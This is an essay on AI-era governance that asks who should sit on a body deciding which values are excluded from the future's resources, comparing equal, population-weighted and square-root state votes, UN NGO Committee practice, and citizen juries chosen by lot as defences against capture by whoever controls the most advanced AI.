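# Who should sit on a body that excludes values from the post-AI future

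## What the body would decide and how it could be dominated

If AI systems outperform people at nearly all work, including research, societies could become far richer and eventually reach other star systems. People would then have to decide who gets which resources and what each group may do with its share. They disagree about morality, and more wealth will not obviously change that. Some want to fill the universe with happy lives. Others want to leave nature alone, worship, or just own things, and a few want things that nearly everyone else finds horrible.

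Each group could get a share of the future to use as it likes. But if some aims are so horrible that they should get no share, somebody has to decide which ones. Anyone who hoped to run the future alone would want to make that decision or control whoever makes it. Who should sit on a body with this power, and how to keep the owner of the strongest AI from running it, are open problems in AI governance and political philosophy.

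### Sharing by trade

The case for sharing relies on moral trade, an exchange that leaves each side better off by its own moral standards. In *Moral Trade*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria worries about farm animals and Paul about global poverty. She offers to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and he agrees. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he likes the deal because several hundred dollars a year now go to the poor in exchange for a small inconvenience to him.

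Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply the idea to whole galaxies in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose most people hold fairly ordinary moral views, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who think the best world is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of a good society, and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy that anyone can reach. Both sides would then get a future close to the best they can imagine, possibly even if the utilitarians are a much smaller group.

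This works because the majority in the example doesn't much care about distant galaxies. Two groups that each want as much matter as possible, for incompatible ends, have far less to offer each other, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think such groups may become common once people are rich enough to satisfy their ordinary wants. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, answer that even these groups can gain by specialising. If one worked on propulsion and the other on turning matter into computers, both would lose less of the universe to delay. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are closer to the truth, a group that cannot get more by trading with its rival can still get more if someone excludes the rival, a nasty consequence that neither pair draws.

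### Why exclude anything

Cruelty is the obvious reason. A group might want to use its share to create minds and torment them, and a trade between that group and its neighbours does nothing for the victims, who are not a party to it. (Ord puts off until the end of his paper the question of whether a moral trade could be bad for people outside it.)

The other reason is threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will then use for things he thinks are worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob would probably have preferred a world without Alice. *Convergence and Compromise* considers, in a footnote, a future in which only 1 percent of all resources go into carrying out threats of the worst kind. If bad things count as much as good things, a future that could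 have been worth 100 is worth 99 minus 1, or 98. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it is worth 99 minus 100, or -1, which is worse than having no future at all.

So there is something to exclude, but it is harder to say exactly what. Existing law forbids blackmail and extortion, but no legal system has drawn the line so that it rules out value-destroying threats in general. *Convergence and Compromise* treats this as a sign that an objective line may be very difficult to find. Also, while cruelty can be part of what a group values, a threat is a tactic that a group with ordinary values might use. A body that judges values would therefore be poorly suited to preventing threats, unless it also took the share of any group that made a policy of them.

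### The ruling and its dangers

An exclusion ruling is a binding decision that nobody may use any share of the future's resources to pursue a given set of values, though people may still believe what they like. The default is what happens to a set of values if the body makes no ruling. Unless stated otherwise, the values then keep their share. Ord uses "default" for what happens if two parties make no deal, and observes that neither will freely accept a deal that leaves it worse off than that. The two uses are connected because a group that has lost its share has nothing to bargain with, so even the credible prospect of a ruling would weaken its position in every trade beforehand.

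A ruling might also be permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how advanced AI could bring about lock-in, a decision about values that later generations cannot in practice reverse. A regime can never be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but it could be much surer of AI supporters. A world government with no competitors might keep its constitution for an extremely long time. Goldstein and Salib are sceptical because lock-in would require an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and history has not produced one. But their account of democracy gives a different reason to worry about permanent rulings. In that account, losers accept a vote because they expect to win a later one, and people whose values had been permanently excluded could not expect that.

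Even honest members could do great harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, the majority could ban activities or goods that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. They compare this to drug law. Most rich countries criminalise the distribution of MDMA and psychedelics, which most people don't care for, a minority prizes, and which are arguably not very harmful to society. MacAskill's short summary for Forethought, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that a hedonist might see this as a ban on the best goods money can buy. Plenty of people would dispute that these drugs do little harm, and a body deciding on exclusions would face the same dispute. The members voting for a ban would mostly believe they were preventing harm, and they would lose almost nothing themselves if it passed.

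### Should a committee do this at all

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) that design by committee would go badly in practice, judging by how committee-driven institutions work today. He was discussing a worldwide collaboration to steer the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can), but the same doubt readily applies to rulings on values. He also dismisses as unrealistic an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future. He would prefer to end the immediate danger first and then pass the question to some process that lets morality keep developing. To show why, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for everyone two thousand years ago.

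This is a good argument for waiting and for making few rulings, but it doesn't avoid ruling altogether, because whoever picks the process, or writes the goals of the AI that protects it, has already decided which aims to tolerate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people specifying the objectives of any AGI have to choose which values to include and which to leave out or count for less, and that they will leave out things humanity later recognises as crucial. If no committee rules on exclusion, an engineer, a company board or a president will, quite possibly without noticing. In a comment, a reader who strongly endorsed Soares's essay raised the other half of the problem, that preserving the future's freedom preserves the possibility of torture.

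Another commenter there objected to the pessimism about international cooperation. Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968 and states signed it in 1972; New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years. These treaties are decent evidence that states can agree quickly when they want to, but they don't answer Soares's doubt that a committee would judge a religion well.

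Nobody appears to have published a full design for a body that makes exclusion rulings. The nearest proposals mostly try to do without one:

- Tyler John, in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), wants to align AGI to a process that is sensitive to every person's entire set of values, so that whatever someone cares about keeps some place in the future. Taken literally, this covers the sadist too, although the strong feelings of everyone else would count against him.
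- Goldstein and Salib oppose radical new institutions and would adapt existing ones. To restrain majorities they point to voting rules that favour minorities, as in the United States Senate, and to rights that ordinary lawmaking cannot touch, as in the Bill of Rights. That protects values from exclusion. It doesn't say who would exclude the cruel ones.
- Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The seats on the body then matter less, and the training of the AIs matters a great deal more.

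Another proposal is to develop AGI through a multinational venture modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium, but it is about who builds the AI. Evidence about who should judge values has to come from less closely related sources: voting theory, plans for governing AI, and existing bodies that ban, exclude or judge.

### Routes of capture

The controller is the person, company, government or coalition that controls the most advanced AI. Capture means getting, by any method, a member or the whole body to decide as the controller wants. Most of the methods are old, but the body doesn't exist and nobody has catalogued the ways to capture it, so what follows is inference.

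The controller can choose the members. This is the least conspicuous method, because members who already agree with the controller don't have to be bribed or break any rules. Moorhouse and MacAskill remark in another context that politicians pick advisers who broadly share their worldview, and a controller with a say in appointments would do the same. Even without that say, a controller who writes the eligibility rules may be able to get members who agree with it.

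It can also decide who counts as a voter. Goldstein and Salib point out that AIs are cheap to copy and that their makers can tune their preferences. Under a rule of one AI, one vote, AI voters could soon outnumber humans, and whoever could pay for the most computing power would hold the most votes. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely carry out a particular human's wishes, or capping AIs' total share of the vote. Under either rule, someone must classify the AIs, and the controller knows more about them than anyone else.

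A controller could also bribe or threaten members. A smaller body is cheaper to bribe, for a reason that Goldstein and Salib take from selectorate theory, a political science model of how leaders stay in power. A leader who needs only a few supporters can keep them cheaply with private gifts, while one who needs half of a large electorate finds it cheaper to build roads and schools for everybody. The same arithmetic applies to bribes. With a billion dollars, a controller could offer 200 million to each of five members on a panel of nine, but only 25 cents each to four billion people, half of humanity. Threatening members or their families is also easier when the body is small, and a threat that works costs even less than a bribe.

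Persuasion is harder to identify. The controller's AI may argue better than anyone the members have met. A member it persuades will feel well informed and may be right, so nobody can forbid persuasion outright.

Finally, the controller can let the members vote freely and then disobey the ruling. A ruling that takes resources from the most powerful party in the world needs an enforcer, and the obvious one is the AI that this party controls.

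### Forcing, blocking and two test cases

Captured votes can do damage in two ways. Forcing means using them to exclude values that the uncaptured members would have admitted, and blocking means using them to prevent the exclusion of values that those members would have excluded. In either case, a captured vote matters only if it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome. The distinction is needed because a safeguard against forcing can make blocking easier. For example, raising the quota, the share of votes needed to pass a ruling, makes it harder to force an exclusion but easier to block one.

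Two invented cases make it possible to compare designs on both counts.

In case A, the controller wants the body to exclude a harmless minority tradition, a moral or religious outlook that 4 percent of people hold. That is about 320 million of some eight billion people, scattered over many countries and a majority in none. Perhaps the controller wants the tradition's resources, or just dislikes it. By default the tradition keeps its share of the future, so the controller has to force a ruling. The controller may not need to capture many votes, since the other 96 percent could be indifferent, and indifferent people are easily talked into a ban.

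In case B, the body is considering whether to exclude cruel values, and the controller holds such values. It wants, for example, to create minds that suffer for its amusement. The default now favours the controller, because cruel values are allowed unless the body votes to exclude them. The controller only has to block that vote, and if it fails, it can still disobey the decision.

If the default were reversed, so that no values got a share until the body approved them, the controller could shut out the tradition by withholding approval, but it would have to win a vote to get its own cruel values included. Members would also have to work out which case they were in, because "harmless" and "cruel" are stipulated here and real disputes don't come with such labels. In case A, the controller would say that the tradition mistreats its children or its animals. In case B, it would call its own values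 an unpopular minority tradition and ask for tolerance.

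## Seats for states, with equal votes or votes by population

States are the obvious candidates for seats, because they already fill most international bodies. The United Nations has 193 member states, with ambassadors, procedures and long practice in voting on disputed questions. People would argue over how many votes each state should have, since China has 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu has fewer than ten thousand. Suppose an exclusion ruling needs two thirds of the votes, a quota many international bodies use for their most important decisions.

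### One state, one vote

Under the UN Charter, member states are sovereign equals, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. The world's many small states won't easily join a body that gives them less than an equal vote if it can decide, perhaps forever, what their people may do with their share of the future.

Equal votes also give a controller many separate governments to capture. To force a ruling with captured votes alone it would need 129 of them, and a scheme that involves 129 governments is hard to keep secret. Nobody has to count people, either. A rule that gives votes to populations needs a census, which a government can falsify, whereas the list of UN members is short, public and rarely changes. (It does leave people out. Taiwan has 23 million inhabitants and no seat.)

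With equal votes, a winning coalition might represent very few people. Worldometer's *Population by country* gives figures for 2026 based on UN estimates. By those figures, the 129 smallest UN members, from Tuvalu (9,362 people) to Somalia (20.3 million), have about 727 million people in total. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French institute for demographic studies, uses the same UN data and gives the world's population as 8.30 billion. Governments representing 8.8 percent of humanity could therefore pass an exclusion ruling even if all the others objected. Blocking a ruling takes only 65 states, and the 65 smallest have 78 million people in total, which is fewer than Germany has and about 0.9 percent of humanity.

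These are worst cases. The 129 smallest states include Norway, Cuba, Israel, Somalia and Switzerland, which agree on little. But a controller would need them to agree on only one ruling, about a tradition most of them have no opinion on, and a small state's vote may be cheap to buy.

Powerful states tolerate equal votes in the General Assembly partly because its resolutions mostly don't bind them. In the Security Council, which can issue binding orders, five of them insisted on a veto. An exclusion ruling is binding by definition, so the founders of this body couldn't persuade powerful states to accept equal votes by making its rulings non-binding.

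### A committee of states that keeps groups out

The UN's Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations is an existing example of governments judging other people's causes. Its 19 member states have one vote each. The committee recommends which charities, campaign groups and other private associations should receive consultative status, which lets them enter UN buildings, speak at meetings and submit statements. Much less is at stake than in an exclusion ruling, because a group that fails to get the status keeps its money and members.

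The UN's rules for granting NGOs consultative status look reasonable. *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), the Economic and Social Council resolution that governs the process, requires an applicant's aims to fit the UN Charter and lets the applicant answer objections before the Committee on NGOs decides. It also gives states the sole power to grant or withdraw status.

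The Council elects the Committee's members by region. CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*, a very critical account from a worldwide alliance of civil society groups, reports that only 20 candidates stood for the 19 seats on 8 April 2026. Of the five regional groups, only Eastern Europe had more candidates than seats, and Belarus lost there with 23 votes to Estonia's 44 and Ukraine's 38. A controller with enough influence inside one of the other four groups could have put a friendly government on the Committee without a contested vote.

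An automatic transcript from the United Nations, *(17th plenary meeting) Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations, 2026 resumed session* (2026), shows how the members work through a list of applicants. The chair reads out each name and asks for questions. If there are none, the chair takes it that the Committee wishes to recommend the applicant, hears no objection and moves on. If any member asks a question, staff send it to the applicant and the application waits. On 19 May 2026, Pakistan asked for a detailed report on one project of the Young Tinker Educational Foundation, and India asked the Zindagi Trust how many schools it had adopted. China asked a human rights centre how it recruits members. When the chair pointed out that the application form already covers this, China asked instead whether recruits need any qualifications, and the chair passed that question on.

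None of these questions is outrageous, but by asking them a state can hold up an application without having to object to it, give a reason or win a vote. In the transcript of the session's closing meeting (United Nations, 2026), the vice-chair reports that of 463 applications, the Committee recommended 90, deferred 322 and closed 49 whose applicants had not replied in time. According to *UN NGO Committee resumed session*, by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which supports activists at the UN, about 70 percent of the new applicants were recommended, against 5.2 percent of those left over from earlier sessions. China, Pakistan and India together asked more than half of the questions.

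The International Dalit Solidarity Network (IDSN), a group based in Denmark that campaigns against caste discrimination, waited the longest. Dalits are the people whom South Asia's caste system puts at the bottom. IDSN applied in 2007, and the Committee first considered its application in January 2008. The Committee then deferred the application 32 times, while India's government sent more than 100 written questions, according to ISHR's *International Dalit Solidarity Network*. In September 2022, ISHR reported, a majority of the Committee refused status to IDSN and eight other groups. On 7 December 2022 (the date given in IDSN's *A long awaited and hard fought victory for us*), the full Economic and Social Council overruled the Committee and granted status to all nine.

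The vote was 24 to 17 with 12 abstentions. The United Nations' *Economic and Social Council Elects Members to Seven Subsidiary Bodies* records the losing side's objections. China's delegate complained that the draft contained only nine names, which left Council members like doctors trying to diagnose a patient from the name alone. India, Bangladesh and others objected to summarily overturning the Committee's work. A parent body usually knows less about a case than the committee that handled it, but after nearly fifteen years of questions, it is hard to believe that the Committee still lacked information about this one. The appeal succeeded narrowly. It won 59 percent of the 41 votes cast, so a two-thirds rule would have kept the network out.

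Appeals like this one are also slow and selective. In June 2023 the United States brought seven more applicants to the Council. Belgium's delegate said they had waited over four years. The American delegate described them as a fraction of 300 unfairly deferred groups, according to the United Nations' *Economic and Social Council Grants 174 Non-Governmental Organizations Consultative Status*.

Removing a group can be much faster than admitting one. In January 2026, according to CIVICUS Lens, Algeria raised questions about two groups that already had status, an Italian organisation and a committee that promotes the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Four days later, Algeria called a vote. The African Charter group had sent its reply in French that morning. Switzerland, which is not a member, asked for time to translate it, and Costa Rica, Israel and the United Kingdom also wanted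 a delay. The motion to delay failed. Eleven of the 19 states then voted to recommend that the Council suspend the African Charter group for a year and revoke the Italian organisation's status.

The effect of delay would depend on the default. A group has no consultative status until the Committee recommends it, so delay keeps the group out. In a body where values keep their share until members rule against them, the same repeated questions would keep values in. They would have protected the tradition in case A, but in case B they would have let one friendly government protect cruelty for fifteen years without defending it. Whoever writes the body's rules would have to limit the time for questions as carefully as they set the number of votes.

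### Votes in proportion to population

The best reason for weighting votes by population is that when the body excludes a set of values, people lose their share, while states as such lose very little. With one vote per state, each inhabitant of Tuvalu counts for as much as 158,000 Indians, and it's not clear how anyone could justify this to the Indians. Population weights also stop a controller from assembling a majority out of tiny countries, because to pass a ruling it would need governments that together represent about five and a half billion people.

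The controller would not need to win over many of those governments. On Worldometer's figures, India has 17.8 percent of the world's population and China 17.0 percent. Their combined 34.8 percent is just over a third, so together they could block any ruling that needs two-thirds of the votes, even without a formal veto. The 18 largest states, from India down to Turkey, hold enough votes to pass one. The seven largest would be enough under a simple majority. If China's government were the controller, it could block every ruling under the two-thirds rule with India's help alone, or without India by winning over the next six largest states.

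India and China won't keep this power forever. *Population Projections by Country to 2100* puts India at 1,680 million people in 2050 and China at 1,260 million. INED's *Projections by countries* puts the world population at 9,664 million, so their joint share would be about 30 percent, and they would need a partner such as Indonesia or the United States to use it. By 2100 their share would be 21 percent. Population weights would therefore need regular updating, and every government would gain from overcounting its own people. Updating the weights also wouldn't change rulings already made. If lock-in is possible, a vote weighted by the populations of the 2030s could settle a question permanently, even though the world's population would be distributed quite differently over the following century.

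A deeper problem is that one government casts all of a country's votes. Even if every government followed the majority of its citizens, a ruling could pass against the wishes of most of humanity. When votes are weighted by population, it could pass with the support of just over half the people in states that hold two thirds of the world's population. That is just over a third of humanity, so nearly two thirds could oppose it. With equal votes, the corresponding minimum is half of 8.8 percent, or 4.4 percent of humanity. Letting each state divide its votes in proportion to its citizens' opinions would fix this, but the division would depend on an honest national vote, which plenty of governments don't hold.

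(The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank weight votes by money rather than people. Here that would hand the most votes to whoever had grown richest from AI, who would very likely be the controller.)

### Penrose's square-root rule

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose showed in 1946 that neither equal votes nor population weights give citizens of different countries the same influence. His argument starts with the chance that one voter decides a yes-or-no vote in a country of N people, which happens only if everyone else splits evenly. If there are 2m other voters and each votes as if tossing a fair coin, the probability of an even split is the number of ways to choose m yes-voters out of 2m, divided by 2 to the power 2m. For large m, this is about 1/√(πm). Since m is about half of N, her chance of deciding the vote is about √(2/(πN)). For 101 voters, the formula gives 7.94 percent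 and the exact answer is 7.96 percent.

If every inhabitant voted, a person in Tuvalu would have about a 1 in 121 chance of swinging the national decision, and a person in India about 1 in 48,000. India has 158,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, but each person's chance is only about 400 times smaller. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* compares this to a random walk. Someone who takes N steps, each randomly left or right, typically ends up about √N steps from the start. Similarly, the typical margin of a coin-toss vote grows in proportion to √N rather than N.

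A citizen's influence on the world body is her chance of deciding her country's vote multiplied by her country's chance of deciding the body's. For citizens everywhere to have equal influence, a state's voting power should grow with the square root of its population, which makes India's chance of deciding the outcome about 400 times Tuvalu's. By this measure, equal state votes give a Tuvaluan about 400 times as much influence as an Indian, while votes weighted by population give an Indian a few hundred times as much as a Tuvaluan.

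The three rules give a controller very different targets. These figures apply each of them to the 193 UN members, with a quota of two thirds and Worldometer's populations:

| Votes | Fewest governments that can pass a ruling | Fewest that can block one | Smallest share of humanity whose governments can pass a ruling | Smallest share whose governments can block one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 129 | 65 | 8.8% | 0.9% |
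| By population | 18 | 2 | about 67% | about 33% |
| By square root of population | 61 | 18 | about 33% | about 10% |

With square-root votes, India and China together would have about 9 percent of the total.

A state's power may not match its number of votes, as the American lawyer John Banzhaf pointed out in 1965. The usual measure of voting power, the Banzhaf index, is named after him. To calculate it for a member, one counts the combinations of the other members' votes in which that member's vote would change the outcome. Dividing this count by the total number of combinations gives the absolute index. Dividing it instead by the sum of all the members' counts gives the member's share of the total power.

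Suppose three states have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a ruling needs 51 to pass. A state is pivotal when its vote decides the outcome, given how the other two vote, which they can do in four ways. The state with 50 votes is pivotal in three of the four, because it can pass a ruling with either or both of the others. The state with 49 votes is pivotal only when the largest votes yes and the smallest votes no, and the state with 1 vote only when the largest votes yes and the middle one votes no. Measured by how often each is pivotal, their shares of power are 60, 20 and 20 percent, so 49 votes give a state exactly as much power as one vote. If a ruling needs 67 votes instead, the two larger states need each other and don't need the third, and the shares become 50, 50 and 0 percent.

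So the quota matters as much as the weights. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, proposed square-root weights for the EU's Council of Ministers with a quota of 62 percent, because at about that level each country's power matches its share of the votes. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, showed that such a quota exists for most distributions of population and estimated how it depends on the number of members. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) recommends the combination as simple, transparent and efficient, but the EU chose a double majority of states and population instead. A rough version of the same calculation gives a quota of about 55 percent for the 193 UN members. With a quota of two thirds, the largest states would have less power than their share of the votes,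 and if rulings had to be unanimous, every state would have the same power.

All of this assumes that people vote as if tossing coins, which real voters don't do. If 193 states voted that way, a proposal would win two thirds of them less than twice in a million tries, but the General Assembly often produces majorities of that size. Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the assumption against American and European election results in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). They found that large electorates produce close results much less often than the square-root rule predicts, and that a voter's chance of being pivotal is roughly proportional to 1/N rather than 1/√N. If so, votes in proportion to population are about fair after all.

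Suppose, for example, that before each vote some common influence, such as the economy or a scandal, sets the probability that any citizen of a country votes yes, and that this probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then every possible tally among the other N−1 voters is equally likely, and the chance of a tie is 1/N. Real countries probably fall somewhere between the coin toss and this model. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) examines how far the rule holds in between.

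The Banzhaf index is also poorly suited to a body that has to resist a controller, though this is an inference. The index gives equal weight to every combination of votes, as if the members decided separately, but captured members all vote the same way. The table is a better guide because it shows how many governments, of what size, somebody has to capture at once, which the index doesn't measure.

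### Voters that can be copied

Any rule that allots votes by population relies on new voters being slow to create. People take about eighteen years to grow up, and governments have had little success in persuading them to have more children. A digital mind, one that runs on a computer, might take minutes to copy. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss how this affects the principle of one person, one vote. A controller that can create voters can win any vote allotted by population, so Goldstein and Salib's worry about AI voters applies especially strongly here.

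With votes by population, a small state could block every ruling by itself once it had registered about 4.2 billion digital citizens, and pass any ruling by itself with 16.6 billion. With votes by the square root of population, it would need roughly 170 billion to block. A state could perhaps still reach these numbers, large as they are. Under the square-root rule, a state could also double its total votes by splitting into four equal parts.

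If states have equal votes, a state gains no votes by adding citizens. This makes the old argument that equal votes avoid disputes over head counts much stronger than it is today. The protection fails, however, if AIs can vote in national elections. The 65 smallest states together have 78 million inhabitants, and a controller that could get 80 million obedient AIs onto their electoral rolls might elect enough governments to block any decision. Each state would first have to admit the AIs as citizens, which is a real obstacle, though it varies from state to state.

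Several remedies are available, and all of them cost something:

- The body could count only biological humans. This is simple and hard to cheat. But if digital minds can suffer, it denies a vote to exactly the beings that case B is about.
- It could cap the total share of votes that AIs hold, as Goldstein and Salib suggest. A controller could still fill the capped part with its own copies. If the cap were 20 percent, it would then need only about 13 percent more to block a ruling.
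- A mind and its copies could share a single vote. Copying would then bring no advantage, but somebody would have to say how much retraining turns a copy into a new mind, using records that the controller probably keeps. The rule would also be harsh on a copy that had lived apart from its original for fifty years and come to disagree with it.
- Each state could keep the weight it had on some date before digital minds existed. Creating voters would then be pointless. So would being born, as far as the weights are concerned: China would still have 17 percent of the votes in 2100, when projections give it about 6 percent of the people.

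Fixing the weights in advance is probably the safest of these options against a controller, because it removes the need to count or classify anyone. It's also the least fair to people born later, and there may be very many of them.

### The tradition and the cruel controller

The 320 million followers of the tradition in case A are a minority in every country, so they get no seat, whether states vote equally or by population. A country of that size would be the fourth most populous in the world, between the United States and Indonesia. Weighting states' votes by population doesn't help people whose own government doesn't represent them.

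Minorities would depend on governments that care about them for some other reason. A group with 4 percent of the vote can decide a close election, so some democracies might take up its cause. An autocracy has less reason to. The history of the Dalit network suggests that the government of the country with the most members of a minority may even be the one most determined to keep that minority out.

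With equal votes, the tradition needs 65 governments to block exclusion, which is easier if its followers have friends in many small countries. The controller needs 129, most of which have nothing at stake and may go along for a small favour. With population weights, the controller can't win unless India or China votes for exclusion, since the other states together hold less than two thirds of the votes. That is decent protection if one of the two is sympathetic and the other is undecided. If both are hostile, the tradition needs a third of all votes from the remaining states, which hold 65 percent, so it must win over about half of them by population.

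In case B, where the controller only has to block, it must capture 65 governments under equal votes, though these may govern less than 1 percent of humanity. Under population weights it needs only two, but those two govern more than a third of humanity. Which system is safer depends on how much harder governments are to capture as their populations grow. If large and small governments are about equally hard to capture, perhaps because the controller only has to win over one leader and a few ministers, equal votes are much safer. If the difficulty rises in proportion to population, population weights are safer by a factor of more than thirty.

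Suppose instead that the cost of capturing a government grows with the square root of its country's population. Capturing the 65 smallest governments then costs nearly as much as capturing India's and China's together, and blocking costs three or four times as much under square-root votes as under either of the other rules. Square-root votes also roughly double the cost of forcing a ruling in case A. This is a better reason for using them here than the one Penrose gave, because it doesn't assume that people vote at random. But nobody has measured what it costs to capture a government, and capturing the dictator of a large country might well cost less than capturing the cabinet of a small democracy.

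## Members chosen by lot

A controller that wants to capture governments can start years ahead, because it knows which governments will vote and who leads them. It couldn't start early if the members were private citizens chosen by lottery a week before they met. Choosing members by lot, known as sortition, would also give some seats to the scattered 4 percent in case A, which no system of state votes does. A body of 150 people drawn at random from all of humanity would include six of them on average.

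Ancient Athens filled most of its institutions by lot, and courts in many countries still pick jurors that way. In recent decades organisers have revived the practice in citizens' assemblies, where a random group of residents spends several days learning about a political question and then recommends an answer. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 40 organisations were running them in over 25 countries. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion, though voters also decided both in referendums. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that the vast majority of assemblies feed into policies that somebody else makes. There is therefore little experience of random groups making binding decisions outside a courtroom.

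### Why a lottery is hard to capture

Two well-known advocates, Alexander Guerrero and Hélène Landemore, would replace elected legislatures with assemblies chosen by lot to end elite domination of politics. According to *Constituency Juries* (2025), which proposes random panels to supervise individual members of parliament, Landemore wants a single assembly for all subjects and Guerrero wants a separate one for each. The political scientist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, thinks replacing elected legislatures goes much too far, but he explains well what a lottery prevents.

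If the members are appointed, the controller can pressure whoever appoints them, and if they are elected, it can pay for campaigns. A fair draw gives it nobody to pressure. Bagg, drawing on the political theorist Peter Stone, explains that any procedure that lets good reasons influence the choice of members also lets in bad ones, while a lottery excludes both. The drawback is that a lottery can't favour honest or wise people.

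A regulator may also go easy on an industry because she hopes to work in it later, even if no one bribes her. A bus driver who serves for two weeks and then returns to her job has no such hopes. The controller would have to bribe or threaten her, and Bagg thinks the police can deal with bribes and threats much more easily than with career incentives.

Officials also move in the same social circles, so they share blind spots. Bagg thinks ordinary people are less attached to a party or an ideology and more willing to change their minds when they learn something new. This openness might help a tradition that educated professionals everywhere look down on.

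### Writing laws and giving verdicts

Bagg distrusts a legislature chosen by lot. Laws can cover any subject and compete with each other for money and attention, so he thinks even gifted people would need years of training to judge them independently. Members who served that long would form factions and start political careers, which would remove the advantage of choosing them by lot. Members who served briefly would depend on the facilitators, the staff who decide what they read, whom they hear and what they discuss first. Giving each group a single topic wouldn't solve this, because the facilitators would divide up the topics and set priorities among them out of public view. Bagg is somewhat more favorable to a chamber chosen by lot alongside an elected one, since parties at least fight over the agenda in public, but the members chosen by lot would still have to judge laws in every field.

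He would instead use random groups as juries, which he calls citizen oversight juries. Service is compulsory and lasts a few weeks at most. The jurors decide only whether the officials behind some decision favoured a private interest over the public's. The law sets the standard and the burden of proof in advance. The jurors learn what they need mainly from the decision's critics and defenders, who argue openly for their own sides, so they don't have to rely on a teacher who only seems neutral.

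Jurors have more discretion when the law defines their question loosely. For a defence contract, they might have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the firm manipulated officials. For a merger, they might only have to find some harm to the public interest, and they would largely decide for themselves what that means. Bagg accepts this because he thinks people can recognise a violation of the public interest without knowing exactly what the public interest requires. For example, people can know that bribing the auctioneer is wrong even if they don't know which auction of radio frequencies would raise the most money.

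His case rests on reasoning and history, such as late medieval Italian republics' use of lotteries to keep factions from rigging elections, rather than on trials of oversight juries. He thinks governments should now run such trials.

### Whether an exclusion ruling is a verdict

In some ways, an exclusion ruling looks like the kind of negative question that Bagg thinks ordinary people answer well. The members vote yes or no on a particular set of values, and each side can have an advocate. They only have to decide whether those values have a place in a good future, not design that future.

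The difficulty with choosing members by lot is the standard they would apply. If the rule is "exclude values that would make the future worse", members need a complete moral outlook to apply it, and the facilitators have as much influence as they would over a random legislature. A narrower rule might exclude values only if people acting on them would make conscious beings suffer for the sake of their suffering. Twelve strangers could apply that rule, and it would exclude the controller's values in case B and allow the tradition's in case A. But it would also allow the values of a group that created suffering minds as a by-product of something else, or one that raised its children so that they could never want to leave. Each time somebody widens the rule to cover such a group, the members have to rely more on their own judgment.

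Somebody also has to write the rule, and writing it is legislation. A controller that can't choose the jurors will try to set the question they decide. If it got the phrase "practices that harm those who cannot consent" into the rule, it could bring a case against any tradition that includes eating meat.

Two of Bagg's assurances also don't apply to this body. He answers the worry about prejudiced juries partly by saying that racial prejudice is less likely to distort a judgment about corruption, but prejudice would distort a ruling on an unpopular religion. And he assumes that jurors can learn the facts in days, but even specialists disagree about whether a computer program suffers.

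So sortition is much better suited to applying a short, strict rule about cruelty than to writing one. It would be even better suited to deciding whether another body's exclusion ruling resulted from capture. Bagg proposes almost this, and he expects the threat of such a review to make capture much rarer.

### From ten thousand letters to one panel

Most people invited to join an assembly say no, so organisers draw the members from volunteers rather than straight from the population. Brett Hennig, a founder of the Sortition Foundation, which recruits for assemblies, said in the discussion *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont et al., 2023) that organisers typically send out 10,000 invitations. The volunteers usually include far too many highly educated people. The organisers then set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and a computer program draws a panel that meets all of them.

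In the ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues examined, the pools held between 70 and 1,727 volunteers, with a median of just over 300. If 10,000 letters typically produce a pool of about that size, roughly 3 percent of people accept. (This is a guess, because the two figures come from different assemblies.)

An acceptance rate that low would let the controller regain influence. It can urge its supporters to accept, even though it can't decide who gets a letter. Suppose they make up 5 percent of the population and half of them accept, while 3 percent of everyone else does. They would then be 47 percent of the pool. Quotas for age, sex and education wouldn't help much, since the controller may have supporters of every age. Compulsory service would help a lot, and both Bagg and *Constituency Juries* call for it. But a world body would have to rely on national governments to enforce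 the duty, and some would excuse whomever they liked.

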